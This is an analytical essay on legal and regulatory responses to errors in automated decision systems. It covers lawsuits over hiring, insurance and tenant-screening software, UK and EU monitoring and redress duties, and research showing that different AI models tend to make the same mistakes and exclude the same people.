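Derek Mobley sued Workday, a supplier of recruitment software, in 2023, alleging that its tools discriminated against him because he is Black, over 40 and disabled (WSB-TV, *Workday faces lawsuit over AI bias in job application screenings*, 2026). He claims that the software kept him out of more than 100 jobs before employers had considered him (Hale, *Workday accused of AI bias in job screening*, 2026). Nobody told Mobley that an algorithm had rejected him. He inferred it from the number and speed of the refusals, one of which arrived at 1.50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied.

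In 2024 Judge Rita Lin allowed Mobley to argue that Workday acted as an agent of the employers, which could make it liable even though it hires nobody for them. In May 2025 she provisionally certified a group of applicants aged 40 and over. She found that they shared the question of whether Workday's recommendation system puts older applicants at a disadvantage, and held that differences in their qualifications and the employers they applied to did not justify withholding notice of the case. The test at this early stage is lenient, and Workday can ask her to reverse the certification after the evidence has been gathered.

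Workday did so on 10 November 2026, while opposing certification of separate classes for race, sex, age and disability. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises the two filings. Workday says the proposed classes would include millions of applicants to hundreds of employers over six years. American age discrimination law requires people to opt in to the age group, and just over 15,000 have done so. Even if only a million people were eligible, about 1.5% of them would have joined.

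Workday also denies that the case concerns a single algorithm. One of the three features at issue compares a CV with a job advert, another measures how well an application fits the job, and the third finds past applicants for recruiters. The company says that two firms built them using different data, and that each employer decides whether to switch them on and how to set them up. It also says there is no evidence that the software scored most of the 15,000.

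The disclosed data do not include applicants' ages, which is a serious gap. Workday says the claimants' expert did not analyse age and gave no opinion on whether the software caused the rejections. The company also says applicants described the same results, rejection or silence, at 112 employers that used a challenged feature and at nearly 500 that did not.

This last comparison is weaker evidence than it seems, because most applications to most employers end in rejection or silence, and the result would be the same even if the software were badly biased. A useful test would compare how often older and younger applicants got through with the features on and off. But the claimants have to supply that comparison, and their case is weak if their expert has not done so.

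Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027. In June 2026 she let claims under California law continue because Workday has its headquarters there, as reported in Law360's *Workday Can't Knock Calif. Law Claims Out Of AI Bias Suit*. She has not decided whether the software discriminates, and nobody has received a remedy.

### Ending nursing care

Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old from Wisconsin, broke his leg and ankle in 2022. UnitedHealth, his insurer, paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation and then stopped, and his family paid for nearly a year of care until he died. His estate is the lead claimant in a class action over nH Predict, a program that estimates how much care a patient will need by comparing them with similar past patients. The former insurance executive Wendell Potter (2026) writes in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands* that the news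 site STAT exposed the algorithm. A refusal letter to one family would not have shown how the company managed thousands of other patients.

The alleged shared fault is that UnitedHealth used these estimates in place of doctors' judgement and made staff follow them. Potter reports that internal documents set a 2023 target of keeping stays within 1% of the predicted length. The complaint alleges that patients overturned about 90% of refusals on appeal but that only about 0.2% appealed. People with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so the 90% figure is not the program's error rate, although it has circulated as one.

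UnitedHealth denies the central allegation. In its *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026), the company says that care coordinators use nH Predict to plan discharges and help decide when to review a patient. It says that coordinators may approve care but only physicians may refuse it, and that physicians do so after looking at the individual patient and without relying on the program.

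Federal law normally requires Medicare patients to complete a four-stage appeal before they sue, and none of the claimants had done so. Judge John Tunheim of the US District Court for the District of Minnesota excused them in his *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025). The claimants alleged that the insurer issued a new refusal whenever a patient won, and paid the few who got near the last stage so that no case could reach a court. If that is true, individual appeals were slow, and winning one sent the patient back to the start. Humana, which faces a similar suit over the same program, argues in its *Defendants' Response to Plaintiffs' Notice of Supplemental Authority* (2025) that precedent in its part of the country does not allow such an exception.

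Tunheim also ruled that federal Medicare law displaced most of the claims, but those based on the insurance contract survived. UnitedHealth stated in its policy documents that clinical staff and physicians make the decisions, so the court can ask whether the company kept this promise without deciding what care each patient needed. This narrower case may be easier to try as a class action, since the promise was in a standard document and the alleged breach was a company-wide practice.

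The insurer then asked the court to deal with the named claimants before turning to evidence about the wider class. Magistrate Judge Shannon Elkins refused in the *Order on Motion to Amend Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2025), partly because the same documents would be relevant to both. Her ruling stopped the insurer from limiting the search for evidence to a handful of files, though it did not certify the class.

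By February 2026 UnitedHealth had produced more than 5,500 documents. In March, in an *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026), Elkins told it to produce much more, going back to 2017. The order covered how nH Predict works, whether UnitedHealth designed it to replace doctors' decisions, what savings the company expected, how it assessed care coordinators, what its internal AI review board had discussed, and government investigations. A Senate inquiry had found that the insurer's refusal rate for this kind of care more than doubled after it began using the program and the subsidiary that runs it. The deadline moved to 29 April because of the volume and age of the records, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Judge gives UnitedHealth until April 29*.

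The court had not certified a class when it last revised its timetable. The *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) had set deadlines of 31 December 2026 for requesting certification and December 2027 for being ready for trial. A *Minute Entry* (2026) records that in September Elkins gave the claimants until mid-October for their expert evidence and asked the parties to propose new dates for the rest. So far the case has produced evidence but no remedy. In July the lawyers filed a *Plaintiffs' Unopposed Motion for Substitution of Parties* (2026) so that the executors of another claimant, William Hull, could take his place.

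A related suit against the insurer Cigna is on a similar timetable. It alleges that software let doctors refuse claims in batches, at about one a second. A *Minute Order* (2026) in that case set an October deadline for the certification motion and a 23 December deadline for Cigna's reply.

### Scoring tenants

Mary Louis, a Black woman in Massachusetts, applied for a flat in 2021 with a housing voucher, a public subsidy that would have covered much of the rent. The building's managers told her that a screening service had turned her down and that they did not accept appeals. The service, run by SafeRent, had given her a low score. She had references showing that she had paid her rent on time for years, but the managers would not override the result.

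She and others sued in 2022, alleging that the score relied heavily on credit history and debts unrelated to rent, and gave no weight to the voucher. Since Black and Hispanic renters tend to have lower credit scores and are more likely to use vouchers, the formula would reject more of them for reasons that had little to do with whether the landlord would be paid. In 2023 the court allowed housing discrimination claims against SafeRent to continue, even though landlords made the final decision.

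SafeRent settled for about $2.3m, roughly half of it for legal fees, without admitting wrongdoing. The judge gave final approval in November 2024. For five years, the company may not give landlords scores for applicants with vouchers, or recommend accepting or declining them, unless an independent body approved by the claimants' side has validated the scoring model. This restriction helps future applicants who never heard of the case, which an award to Louis alone would not have done.

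The court certified the class only for the settlement, so SafeRent never got to argue at trial that each tenant was refused for other reasons. The public also learned little about how the model worked. The case is therefore a weak precedent for common proof. It is better evidence that a supplier may change a product when defending it would be expensive.

### Does one algorithm make common proof easier?

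When one program makes the decisions, claimants can share the common question that was missing in *Dukes*. Software applies the same instructions to every file, and its designers write down what they wanted it to do. Claimants can examine one model instead of asking thousands of managers why they rejected someone. If the records survive, an expert can also run tests like those Stewart proposes.

Defendants answer that the program was only one influence on each result, since employers configured it differently, suppliers updated it, and a person may have made the final choice. Suppose 100,000 older and 100,000 younger applicants are equally qualified, and a screening tool passes 24% of the older group and 30% of the younger. About 6,000 older applicants missed the next stage because of the difference. But the tool rejected 76,000 older applicants, so there is only about an 8% chance that any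 one of them would otherwise have passed. If employers hire one in ten of those who pass, older applicants lost about 600 jobs to the bias, and the chance that a particular rejected applicant lost one falls to about 0.8%.

In this example, the evidence of discrimination is overwhelming and common to everyone, but the evidence that any named person lost a job because of it is very weak. Rerunning a corrected tool could identify most of the 6,000, but not the 600, because nobody knows whom the employers would have hired. Using a single algorithm makes it easier to prove the fault and to get an order changing the system, but helps much less in showing who should receive how much compensation. Averaged compensation would pay many people who lost nothing.

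Common proof is sometimes possible even when people take part in the decisions. If UnitedHealth disciplined staff who departed from the predictions, the pressure to follow them was a shared cause. If 122 medical directors reached independent judgements, as the company maintains, its case looks more like Wal-Mart's. Whether common proof is possible here depends on the company's internal targets and how often doctors disagreed with the program, so disclosure of both before certification is important.

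Claimants can also base their case on a loss that doesn't depend on individual outcomes. In their *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026), the Lokken claimants argue that customers overpaid for insurance because they did not get the promised review by doctors. An expert could estimate one price difference for everyone. This makes the case easier to certify, but a partial premium refund is poor compensation for a family that paid for a year of care. The claimants plead ordinary compensation as an alternative.

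UnitedHealth has won permission to argue that courts may not revise prices a regulator has approved. The class definition is another problem. It includes only people refused benefits "due to" the use of nH Predict, so the court cannot list the members without deciding whether nH Predict caused the refusals, which the company disputes. Bloomberg Law's *UnitedHealth Unit Defeats Class Bid Over HIV Prevention Coverage* (2026) reports that a judge in the same district refused certification in another case because an expert had to infer from claims data who belonged to the class. A log showing when staff opened an nH Predict report would be better evidence, but it wouldn't prove that the report caused the refusal.

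### Arbitration clauses and trade secrets

Many American contracts require customers and workers to take disputes to a private arbitrator, one at a time. In *AT&T Mobility v. Concepcion* (2011), a couple sued over a $30.22 tax charge on a phone advertised as free. Their contract banned class actions, and the Supreme Court held that federal law overrode a California rule against enforcing such bans. It upheld similar bans in employment contracts in 2018. The federal consumer finance regulator tried to stop financial firms from using arbitration clauses to block class actions, but Congress cancelled its rule in 2017.

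Supporters of arbitration say it is quicker and cheaper than court, and it can be for a customer with a large individual claim. But each arbitrator sees only one case, so an arbitration clause can make a single error that affects many customers look like a series of unrelated complaints.

Lawyers have responded by filing thousands of arbitrations at once. In 2020 a judge ordered the delivery company DoorDash to arbitrate with more than 5,000 couriers, which meant over $9m in filing fees for the company. Firms have since rewritten their clauses to handle such claims in batches. Public agencies can still sue, because they have not signed the contract. A court may also find that the customer never properly agreed to arbitrate. This happened recently when xAI tried to send a dispute over subscription renewals to arbitration. Bot Mutiny reports that the judge found the notice on xAI's sign-up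 page too inconspicuous.

People rejected by software may sometimes be better placed than customers to sue collectively, since they often have no contract with the supplier that could require arbitration. But employers can put an arbitration clause in the application form. European and British consumers have more protection against these clauses. In Britain, for example, an arbitration clause does not bind a consumer whose claim is for £5,000 or less.

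Trade secrecy is usually easier to overcome in court than in an individual complaint, because a judge can let the claimants' lawyers and experts examine confidential material while forbidding them to publish it. In Lokken, Elkins did refuse access to nH Predict's source code, data, rules and underlying medical guidelines, but her reason was that they were irrelevant to the contract claims. The claimants may not need the code to show that managers told staff to follow the program's predictions, but they would probably need the data, or at least a way to test the program, to show that the predictions were wrong.

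Confidential disclosure helps the people in the case much more than it helps anyone else. In a *Joint Motion to Continue Sealing* (2026), both sides asked the court to keep some filed documents sealed. A patient insured by another company that uses nH Predict may have to sue separately to see similar documents.

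## The case for making firms find their own errors

UnitedHealth always had the records that the Lokken claimants went to court to see. Most deployers likewise hold the inputs and outputs of every decision, while each person they refuse has only the letter about their own case. Supporters of a duty on deployers to find their own errors think it unreasonable to expect people to report an error that only the deployer can see. They want the deployer to monitor its decisions, tell the people it has wronged, correct the errors and pay compensation without waiting for anyone to ask.

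### Correction without a claim

When officials decided every case by hand, their slowness gave people some protection. An office that misread the law could get through only so many files before somebody won an appeal and forced it to change. Software can decide every case in the country before the first appellant wins, and if everyone affected appealed, they would overwhelm the tribunals. Errors can also spread between agencies through shared data, so a false suspicion of benefit fraud can lead to a tax investigation.

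One academic proposal for European public bodies would add duties before and after deployment. An independent authority would have to license each system before it is used. The public body's own assessment would not be enough, because the body and its supplier both want the project to go ahead. People would have a right not to be affected by decisions from an unlicensed system, and those decisions could be void.

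After deployment, a public body that was on notice of possible harm would have to suspend the system, report the fault to the licensing authority and put things right for everyone affected, without requiring individual claims. Other bodies using the same system would have to help. This last stage, *automated redress*, depends on good records of what each system decided.

Suspending a system because of possible harm could do a lot of damage. Switching off South Africa's grant software, for example, could have stopped payments to millions of people as well as the wrongful refusals. It would be safer to suspend only the refusals, or return to an earlier version, until someone understands the fault. The proposal also relies on somebody reporting the error, so when nobody outside the agency can see it, a duty to correct errors is of little use unless the agency must also look for them.

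### What British financial firms must already do

British financial firms have a version of both duties. The FCA's *Good and Poor Practice on identifying and rectifying harm* (FG26/2, 2026) explains them with examples from the regulator's supervision. A firm must have controls that can identify recurring or systemic problems, and must take reasonable steps to remedy those that cause complaints. Under the Consumer Duty, a firm that finds it has caused harm must also act in good faith to put it right, even if no one has complained. The standard is what a prudent firm would reasonably do, and the FCA lets firms choose their methods.

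A firm must also consider whether to tell the regulator, the FCA. Under the general rule, it must disclose anything the FCA would reasonably expect to know, which probably includes a systemic fault for which it is offering redress. A more specific rule requires notification in the most serious cases, especially when the firm expects a large redress bill. Firms should consider how likely a problem is as well as how bad it would be, so they should sometimes report one before they are certain of it. In March 2026 the FCA finalised further guidance on reporting "emerging issues", according to A&O Shearman's *UK FCA and FOS joint consultation and final policy*. Early reports are particularly useful when several firms rent the same model, because usually only the FCA can compare the reports.

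The examples in FG26/2 are most helpful on how far back to search. In one, an insurer found that a software change had caused it to miscalculate some premiums. It first planned to include only customers from the date it noticed the error, but then traced the error back to its start and included everyone affected since. The examples of poor practice include a firm that began its search at the start of its last financial year without checking earlier sales, and another that left out former customers without trying to contact them.

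The FCA permits both opt-in and opt-out exercises, but considers opt-out more likely to reach most of the people affected. Under opt-in, people miss out because they don't see the letter, put off answering it or are too ill to deal with it. But two weeks after giving this view, the FCA published car finance rules that require customers who have not complained to opt in.

The FCA is also wary of firms setting a minimum amount below which they won't pay customers what they are owed, though it does not ban this. One firm refused to pay anyone owed less than £250 without analysing who would lose out, which the FCA calls poor practice. But it approves of how an insurer responded when its system charged slightly wrong prices for one day. The insurer fixed the fault and, because the error had made almost no difference to what customers paid, wrote to those affected and invited them to complain if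 they wished.

A high minimum for repayments can be very profitable for firms. If a firm owes 100,000 people £100 each, a £250 minimum lets it keep £10m, and these people are the least likely to sue because each has so little to gain. The best argument for a minimum is that finding and paying someone can cost more than they are owed. That is a real concern with former customers who have moved house, but crediting an existing account costs very little, so the minimum for account holders should be close to zero.

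FG26/2 is less helpful on finding errors that nobody has complained about. Much of its advice on detection concerns complaints. One firm groups them by cause every month, and noticed that a surge on a single day coincided with a system change. Another has a central team that combines complaints with sales data and social media posts, which is closer to what finding a hidden fault requires. In three further examples, firms discovered system errors that had produced wrong prices or charges, but the FCA does not explain how. None of the examples involves an applicant whom a firm rejected.

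### Monitoring under the EU's AI Act

The AI Act divides the work between the provider, the company that builds a high-risk system, and the deployer, the organisation that uses it. The provider must collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its life, and report serious incidents to the market surveillance authority, normally within 15 days of learning of them. These include breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, as well as deaths and serious damage to property. A hiring tool that unlawfully screened out older applicants could therefore qualify, although no single rejection would look like an incident.

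The deployer must monitor the system according to the provider's instructions. If the deployer has reason to think the system may put health, safety or fundamental rights at risk, it must suspend use of the system and inform the provider and the authority. Banks can meet the monitoring duty by following the governance rules in financial services law.

Deployers must also keep the system's logs for at least six months. If a fault runs for two years before anyone notices, a deployer that keeps only the minimum will have logs for just the last quarter of that time. Stewart's proposed three years would cover all of it. These duties also do not require the deployer to reopen past decisions or compensate anyone.

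The 2026 amendment in practice delayed these duties, like the right to an explanation, until 2 December 2027 for systems used in hiring, credit scoring and public benefits, and many older systems will remain exempt. For AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices, the delay lasts until 2 August 2028.

### What the FCA found

The FCA spoke to around 140 financial firms during 2025. MLex's *UK FCA flags challenges overseeing AI use by third-party suppliers in finance* (2026) reports that firms found it a "challenge" to judge whether their suppliers' use of AI fitted their own risk frameworks. A lender that rents its model may not know that the supplier has changed something, let alone whether the change affected who gets a loan.

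On 19 October 2026 the FCA published *AI in financial services* (2026), a collection of good and poor practice drawn from its supervision, its contact with industry and its AI Lab, where firms can test systems with its help. The collection covers the Consumer Duty and vulnerable customers, governance and accountability, and operational resilience, according to LawFuel's *FCA Issues Guidance for Firms on Their Use of AI* (2026).

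The FCA found that firms were deploying AI faster than they were learning to govern it. *Data Quality for AI Governance* (Wraight, 2026) lists weak oversight, unclear accountability and gaps in monitoring, and *FCA guidance warns about ‘overreliance’ on AI providers* (O’Hanlon, 2026) adds dependence on suppliers. Law360's *FCA Poised To Crack Down On Industry-Wide AI Failings* reports that the regulator detected failings at more than 200 companies and that lawyers expect tougher supervision and enforcement in response.

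This is a count of firms, so it doesn't measure how many customers received a wrong decision. A badly monitored model may still work well. But a firm with gaps in its monitoring can't know that, and its failure to report errors is weak evidence that there are none.

An earlier FCA review of how firms monitor customer outcomes, summarised in Regulation Tomorrow's *FCA good and poor practice examples in relation to monitoring consumer outcomes* (2026), lets smaller firms track fewer indicators if they can demonstrate how they identify and address harm. This is sensible for a small broker, but a small lender using a big supplier's model may see only a handful of cases from the group the model disadvantages, too few to reveal a pattern.

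The Mills Review, published in July as *AI and the future of retail financial services* (Mills, 2026), recommends that the FCA use AI in its own supervision to look for patterns across firms. The FCA decides whether to adopt the review's recommendations, and LawFuel reports that it is already building them into its work.

The review, which drew on 140 written submissions, meetings and consumer research, describes five roles for people working with AI. They range from the operator, who uses AI as a tool, to the observer, who monitors outcomes while the system acts within agreed limits. An employee who approves every refusal might notice that part-time workers keep being refused, but an observer will notice only what the monitoring measures. Mills also expects outcome testing to become harder where models change quickly. AI companies released more than 20 frontier models during the review.

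### A monitoring routine

A workable routine starts with a random sample of decisions. Suppose a lender decides a million applications a year, or about 83,000 a month. Each month it picks 500 at random and gives them to reviewers who cannot see the software's answer, so that they aren't tempted to agree with it. At half an hour each, the reviews take 250 hours a month, or the work of about two people. A much larger lender would not need a larger sample, because the precision of a random sample depends almost entirely on the number of decisions sampled.

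If a fault makes 2% of decisions wrong, the sample will typically include about ten of those wrong decisions. The sample is much less likely to reveal rare faults. A fault that makes 0.1% of decisions wrong affects a thousand people a year, but there is a 61% chance that a given month's sample will include none of their cases.

Like South Africa's grant tribunal, the reviewers need to get evidence from outside the system and apply the law instead of the software's specification. To check the grant decisions, someone would have had to ask applicants where the money came from.

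When a lender refuses a loan, nobody knows whether the applicant would have repaid. The lender can find out by approving a small random share of the people just below its pass mark and seeing whether they repay. It will lose money on some of them, but without this test it learns only about the people its model already approves.

The lender should also track outcomes by group and by software version. If a new version cut the approval rate for part-time workers from 55% to 40%, and they made up a tenth of applicants, the overall rate would fall by only 1.5 percentage points, which managers might put down to the time of year. But among 8,300 part-time applicants a month, chance typically moves the rate by only about half a point, so a 15-point drop is far too large to be chance. There could be an innocent explanation, such as a change in who is applying, but someone should check.

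This comparison can't detect a fault that has been there since the first version, which is one reason to keep sampling. It also requires the lender to know who belongs to each group, and many firms don't record ethnicity or disability. Tracking many groups also produces false alarms. If a lender checks 40 groups each month with a test that gives a false alarm 5% of the time, it will get about two false alarms a month. Requiring a change of three standard deviations reduces this to about one every nine months.

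The lender should set the threshold for stopping the system before launch, when nobody has a bad result to explain away. If reviewers normally find ten errors in 500 files, it might suspend automated refusals when they find 20. Chance alone would trigger a suspension less than once in 20 years. If the error rate doubled, the lender would have a roughly even chance of stopping in the first month, and if it tripled, about a 98% chance. A lower threshold would catch more faults but cause more needless interruptions. During a suspension, the software could keep approving people while staff handle the refusals.

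Finally, the lender has to find when the fault began and which decisions it changed. If it has released 64 versions and the fault has persisted since it first appeared, it can test a version in the middle, discard the half that cannot contain the first faulty version, and repeat. Six tests will find that version. The lender can then run the corrected software on the stored inputs for every decision made since that version's release and list the ones that change. Without decision records, it would have to write to everyone it refused and ask them to apply again, which would make the remedy opt-in.

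### Why a firm may prefer not to look

The main objection to relying on firms is that finding an error can be expensive for them. Suppose a lender's software wronged 50,000 people, and the lender owes each of them £400. If the lender finds the fault and follows the rules, it pays £20m. If it doesn't look, and there is a 10% chance that someone else discovers the fault, it can expect to pay £2m plus a tenth of any fine. On these figures alone, looking is cheaper only if the fine would exceed £180m. In general, if *R* is the redress owed and *d* the chance of discovery, looking is cheaper only if the fine would be more than *R*(1 − *d*)/*d*.

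Real firms have other reasons to look for errors, since they lose business when they refuse good borrowers and their liability grows every month the fault continues. But these are mostly reasons to fix the software, which a firm can do quietly without searching past cases. Car lenders rejected 99% of commission complaints when the FCA left them to deal with past loans, so there is little reason to expect firms to volunteer large sums.

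One remedy is to make an individual personally responsible. Under Britain's Senior Managers Regime, the FCA can take action against a named executive who failed to take reasonable steps to prevent a breach in their area. No firm asked Mills to change this model, though many were unsure how to comply with it as they automate more. Rundle (2026), in *BCLP lawyer David Rundle*, argues that AI exposes a gap in senior managers' accountability and that the FCA's October paper does little to clarify what the regulator expects.

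Personal liability could also backfire, because an executive who would be punished if the sample revealed a fault may prefer a smaller sample. It would be better to hold executives responsible for monitoring and for acting on the results. They could then report a bad result from the monthly sample with less fear, but would still be held responsible if they had never commissioned a sample.

Outside audits make discovery more likely, so the fine needed is smaller. If the chance of discovery rises from 10% to 50%, the fine in the example has to exceed only £20m. FG26/2 describes an insurer that asked a compliance consultant to focus its next audit on the areas where harm was most likely. But the insurer chose and paid the consultant, who may want to be hired again. An audit would be stronger if the regulator chose the auditor and the auditor chose which decisions to re-examine. The auditor should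 also read the list of software changes, because an unannounced fix that suddenly alters thousands of outcomes is a good reason to check earlier decisions.

Fines make less sense for a benefits agency, because taxpayers pay them, and the agency saves public money for as long as it wrongly refuses people. An independent authority that could suspend automated refusals would probably deter the agency more.

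Regulators can also be more lenient with firms that report their errors early. The FCA already takes prompt reporting into account when it sets fines. Any discount should apply only to the fine, because the people wronged are owed the same amount however the firm behaved afterwards. In the example, the lender would still have to pay £20m in compensation, so waiving the fine will persuade it to report only if it expects to be caught.

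Competition authorities encourage cartel members to confess by letting the first one to do so escape its fine, so each member worries that another will confess first. A lender with a fault in its own software has no other firm that might report it first, although an employee might. But if ten lenders rent the same faulty model, any of them could find the fault and report it first, and the other nine would have to explain why they had not.

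## How often AI systems make the same mistakes

The case for doing more than reviewing decisions one by one depends on how often errors have a common cause. A single system can repeat a fault across cases, and firms that buy from the same supplier can share a fault. Separately built models can also make the same mistakes if they learned from the same data or contain the same components.

### Within one system

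*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* examines records from pymetrics, a company that scored job applicants on how they played online games. The data cover 4.2 million applications for 1,746 positions at 156 employers between 2018 and 2022.

An auditor who looked only at pymetrics' overall recommendation rates would have missed disparities in individual positions. Pymetrics recommended 52.5% of Black applications and 58.3% of white ones, a ratio of 0.90. American regulators generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign. When the researchers checked each position separately, the ratio for Black applicants was below 0.8 in 10.6% of positions, by more than chance would explain. These positions received about a quarter of all applications from Black applicants. If pymetrics had recommended Black applicants for these positions as often as each position's most favoured group, another 11,513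 applications would have passed.

Large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots, are less consistent than conventional software. *Monocultural Biases* (Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona, 2026) put every hiring choice to each model 20 times because the answer can change between attempts. A rejected applicant might therefore succeed by trying again, whereas pymetrics reused people's game results for 330 days. But this randomness doesn't remove a bias. If a model picks older candidates 45% of the time when it should pick them half the time, luck plays a part in every rejection, but older candidates still lose 50,000 interviews over a million choices.

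### Counting the people everyone fails

Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, introduced the term *outcome homogenization* for the same people getting a bad result from every decision-maker. They measure it by dividing the share of people whom every system fails by the share expected if the failures were unrelated. The expected share is the product of the systems' failure rates.

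Suppose three lenders each wrongly refuse 200 of the same 1,000 good borrowers. If their mistakes are unrelated, all three will refuse about 0.8% of the borrowers (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2), or eight people. The measure is the actual number refused by all three divided by this expected number, so it is 1 if they all refuse the same eight people, 5 if they all refuse the same 40, and 25 if they all refuse the same 200. Each lender's error rate is 20% in every case, so checking the lenders one at a time would not show the difference.

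The ratio can look alarming when few people are affected. If each lender wrongly refused only 20 people, and they were the same 20, the ratio would be 2,500. Studies also differ in what they count as a failure. Some count wrong answers, but hiring studies usually count rejections, because nobody knows how well the rejected applicants would have done the job.

Bommasani and colleagues tested whether sharing training data makes models more likely to fail the same people. In one test, which used 1,000 German loan records, models trained on the same records usually failed the same people more often than models trained on separate samples, even though both groups were almost equally accurate. This is weak evidence about lending because the models did not act as rival lenders. One predicted whether the loan was good and the other whether it was large.

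Sharing a component can also reduce how many failures models have in common. In an experiment with photographs, models trained from scratch on one small dataset shared more failures than models adapted from a single large model. Bommasani and colleagues suspect that the large model's broader training kept the adapted versions from learning the small dataset's quirks.

### One supplier, many employers

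At pymetrics, 42 models served more than one employer, so someone who applied to two employers that shared a model could get the same score twice. This was rare, and more often different models scored an applicant using the same game results. Of those who applied for four positions, 10% received no recommendation. If the decisions had been unrelated, about 3% would have received none, given the average rejection rate of 42%.

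The difference need not consist of errors, since someone who plays the games badly may really be less suited to the jobs. To show that the pattern is unusual, *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* compares it with an earlier experiment, in which researchers sent 83,000 invented applications to 108 large American firms. Rejection everywhere was about as common as chance predicts. But the researchers had tried to make the CVs equally attractive, so employers had little to agree about. Real applicants differ, and even independent employers would agree about some of them.

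In the study's more informative simulation, 495 pymetrics models scored 939 real applicants, and every applicant passed at least 52 of them. However, an applicant would have needed to apply to about 25 related positions to bring the risk of being rejected by all of them below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent. Further applications were still worth sending, but the use of one supplier made each one less valuable.

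### Different models, same mistakes

*Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (Toups, Bommasani and colleagues, 2023) covers commercial services from 2020 to 2022. On one set of spoken-digit recordings, systems from Microsoft, IBM and Google had error rates ranging from 22% to 47%. If their errors had been independent, all three would have failed on about 2.7% of the recordings, but all three failed on 12.9%.

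Improving one service corrected few of the mistakes that all three made. These shared mistakes were 27% of those a service could have corrected but, on average, only 10% of those it did correct. Toups and colleagues also compared models with dermatologists on a set of skin images, and found that the dermatologists' successes and failures overlapped even more than the models' did. A human reviewer is therefore not necessarily independent.

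*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* has the broadest measurements. It uses 349 models' answers to 12,032 multiple-choice questions on one public leaderboard, and 71 models' answers to 14,042 questions on another, Helm. It also uses ratings that 20 models gave to 1,800 pairings of a CV with a job description.

The study measures how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. This avoids counting two good models as similar because both answer correctly. On Helm, where each question has three wrong answers, the average pair agreed 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time for random guessing. On the larger leaderboard, the average was 42%, compared with 13% for guessing. One Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer more than 99% of the time, although neither company had announced a connection between the models.

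When two models both got a question wrong, they were more likely to give the same wrong answer if they came from the same developer, by about two percentage points on Helm and seven on the other, larger leaderboard. Sharing a basic design added about eight points on the larger leaderboard. More accurate models also agreed more often. The study's estimates for Helm imply that two models from different companies, each one standard deviation more accurate than average, would give the same wrong answer to about 74% of the questions they both got wrong.

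Part of this agreement may come from the questions. Good models mostly miss the hard ones, which may have one especially plausible wrong answer. If the answer key itself is wrong, two good models will both give the right answer and be marked wrong. But the CV ratings show a similar pattern. The typical correlation between two models' departures from the human ratings was about 0.65, and it was higher for more accurate models. The models in these datasets are now old, and if the trend with accuracy has continued, their successors may be more alike in their errors.

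This is a problem for firms that use one LLM to check another. The study found that models acting as judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, because they marked a wrong answer as correct whenever they would have given the same answer. A lender that buys its checking model from a different company could still miss many of the first model's errors.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) reports a correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of three older models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. This figure is less informative than it seems because each error is the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for every model. Even two models that gave every event a 50% chance would have perfectly correlated errors.

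### Agreement about older applicants

In the newest hiring measurements, Bone and colleagues tested ten recent LLMs, all small enough to run on one graphics processor, before and after *post-training*, the stage that turns a raw text predictor into a usable assistant. Each model chose which of two candidates to interview for jobs in 76 occupations. The researchers varied one candidate's name and graduation date to suggest a different race, sex or age.

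A candidate counted as excluded if at least nine of the ten models chose the rival more than half the time. If the models' choices had been coin tosses, about 1% of candidates would have been excluded. The actual share was 5.6% before post-training and 17.3% afterwards.

Most of the increase came from reasons other than race, sex or age. After post-training, the models gave more weight to how well people's skills and experience fitted the job, as employers would want, and so agreed more about who was qualified. But the average exclusion rate was 20.1% for the older versions of candidates and 14.5% for the otherwise identical younger versions, so qualifications cannot explain this gap. Eight of the ten models became less favourable to older candidates after post-training.

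Mobley alleges this kind of bias at a single supplier, Workday. If most models have it, employers can't avoid it by switching suppliers, and an employer that checks only its own system can't tell how widespread it is. Bone and colleagues want regulators to run standard tests that compare bias across firms. Their test used short profiles instead of full CVs, so its percentages may not apply to real recruitment.

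*Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) points out that shared components are one likely cause of such similarities. So a regulator that found the same bias at ten firms would need to ask which components each had used to build its system.

### Does it matter if firms agree?

*Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) showed that algorithmic monoculture, in which many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm, can harm employers too. In its model, two firms take turns hiring one person each from the same pool. Each firm can rank the candidates using its own human evaluator or an algorithm that is more accurate but gives both firms the same ranking. If both use the algorithm, the firm that hires second gets the algorithm's second choice, whereas its own evaluator would have given it an independent ranking.

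Suppose two firms each hire one of three candidates, who are worth 10, 5 and 0 to either firm, and a ranking is less likely the more pairs of candidates it puts in the wrong order. If each firm uses its own human evaluators, who put the best candidate first 57% of the time, the two hires are worth 12.41 in total on average. If both firms use the same algorithm, which puts the best candidate first 59% of the time, the total falls to 12.33. Yet each firm does better by choosing the algorithm, whatever the other firm does.

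The loss from sharing an algorithm is small, and sharing gives a better result if the algorithm ranks the best candidate first 61% of the time. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) proves a limit on the loss in this type of hiring market and concludes that monoculture does not seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare there. For people wronged by automated decisions, who gets left out matters more than overall welfare.

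*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, which Raghavan co-wrote, questions whether sharing an algorithm leaves more people without jobs. If there are 90 jobs and 100 candidates, ten people will be unemployed whether the firms use one algorithm or 90. A candidate rejected by one firm may still be hired by another that uses the same algorithm, because the first firm's runner-up may be the next firm's top choice. Even when firms use different algorithms, a candidate whom every algorithm ranks second can end up without a job if each firm has a different favourite.

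*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* simulates firms using LLMs to choose which applicants to interview. In one version, 20 firms each interviewed the top quarter of applicants for the same job. When the firms used a variety of LLMs, about 20% of applicants received no interview, though some of these may have been poor candidates. The figure would have been about 0.3% if the firms had chosen at random, and 75% if they had all used the same LLM.

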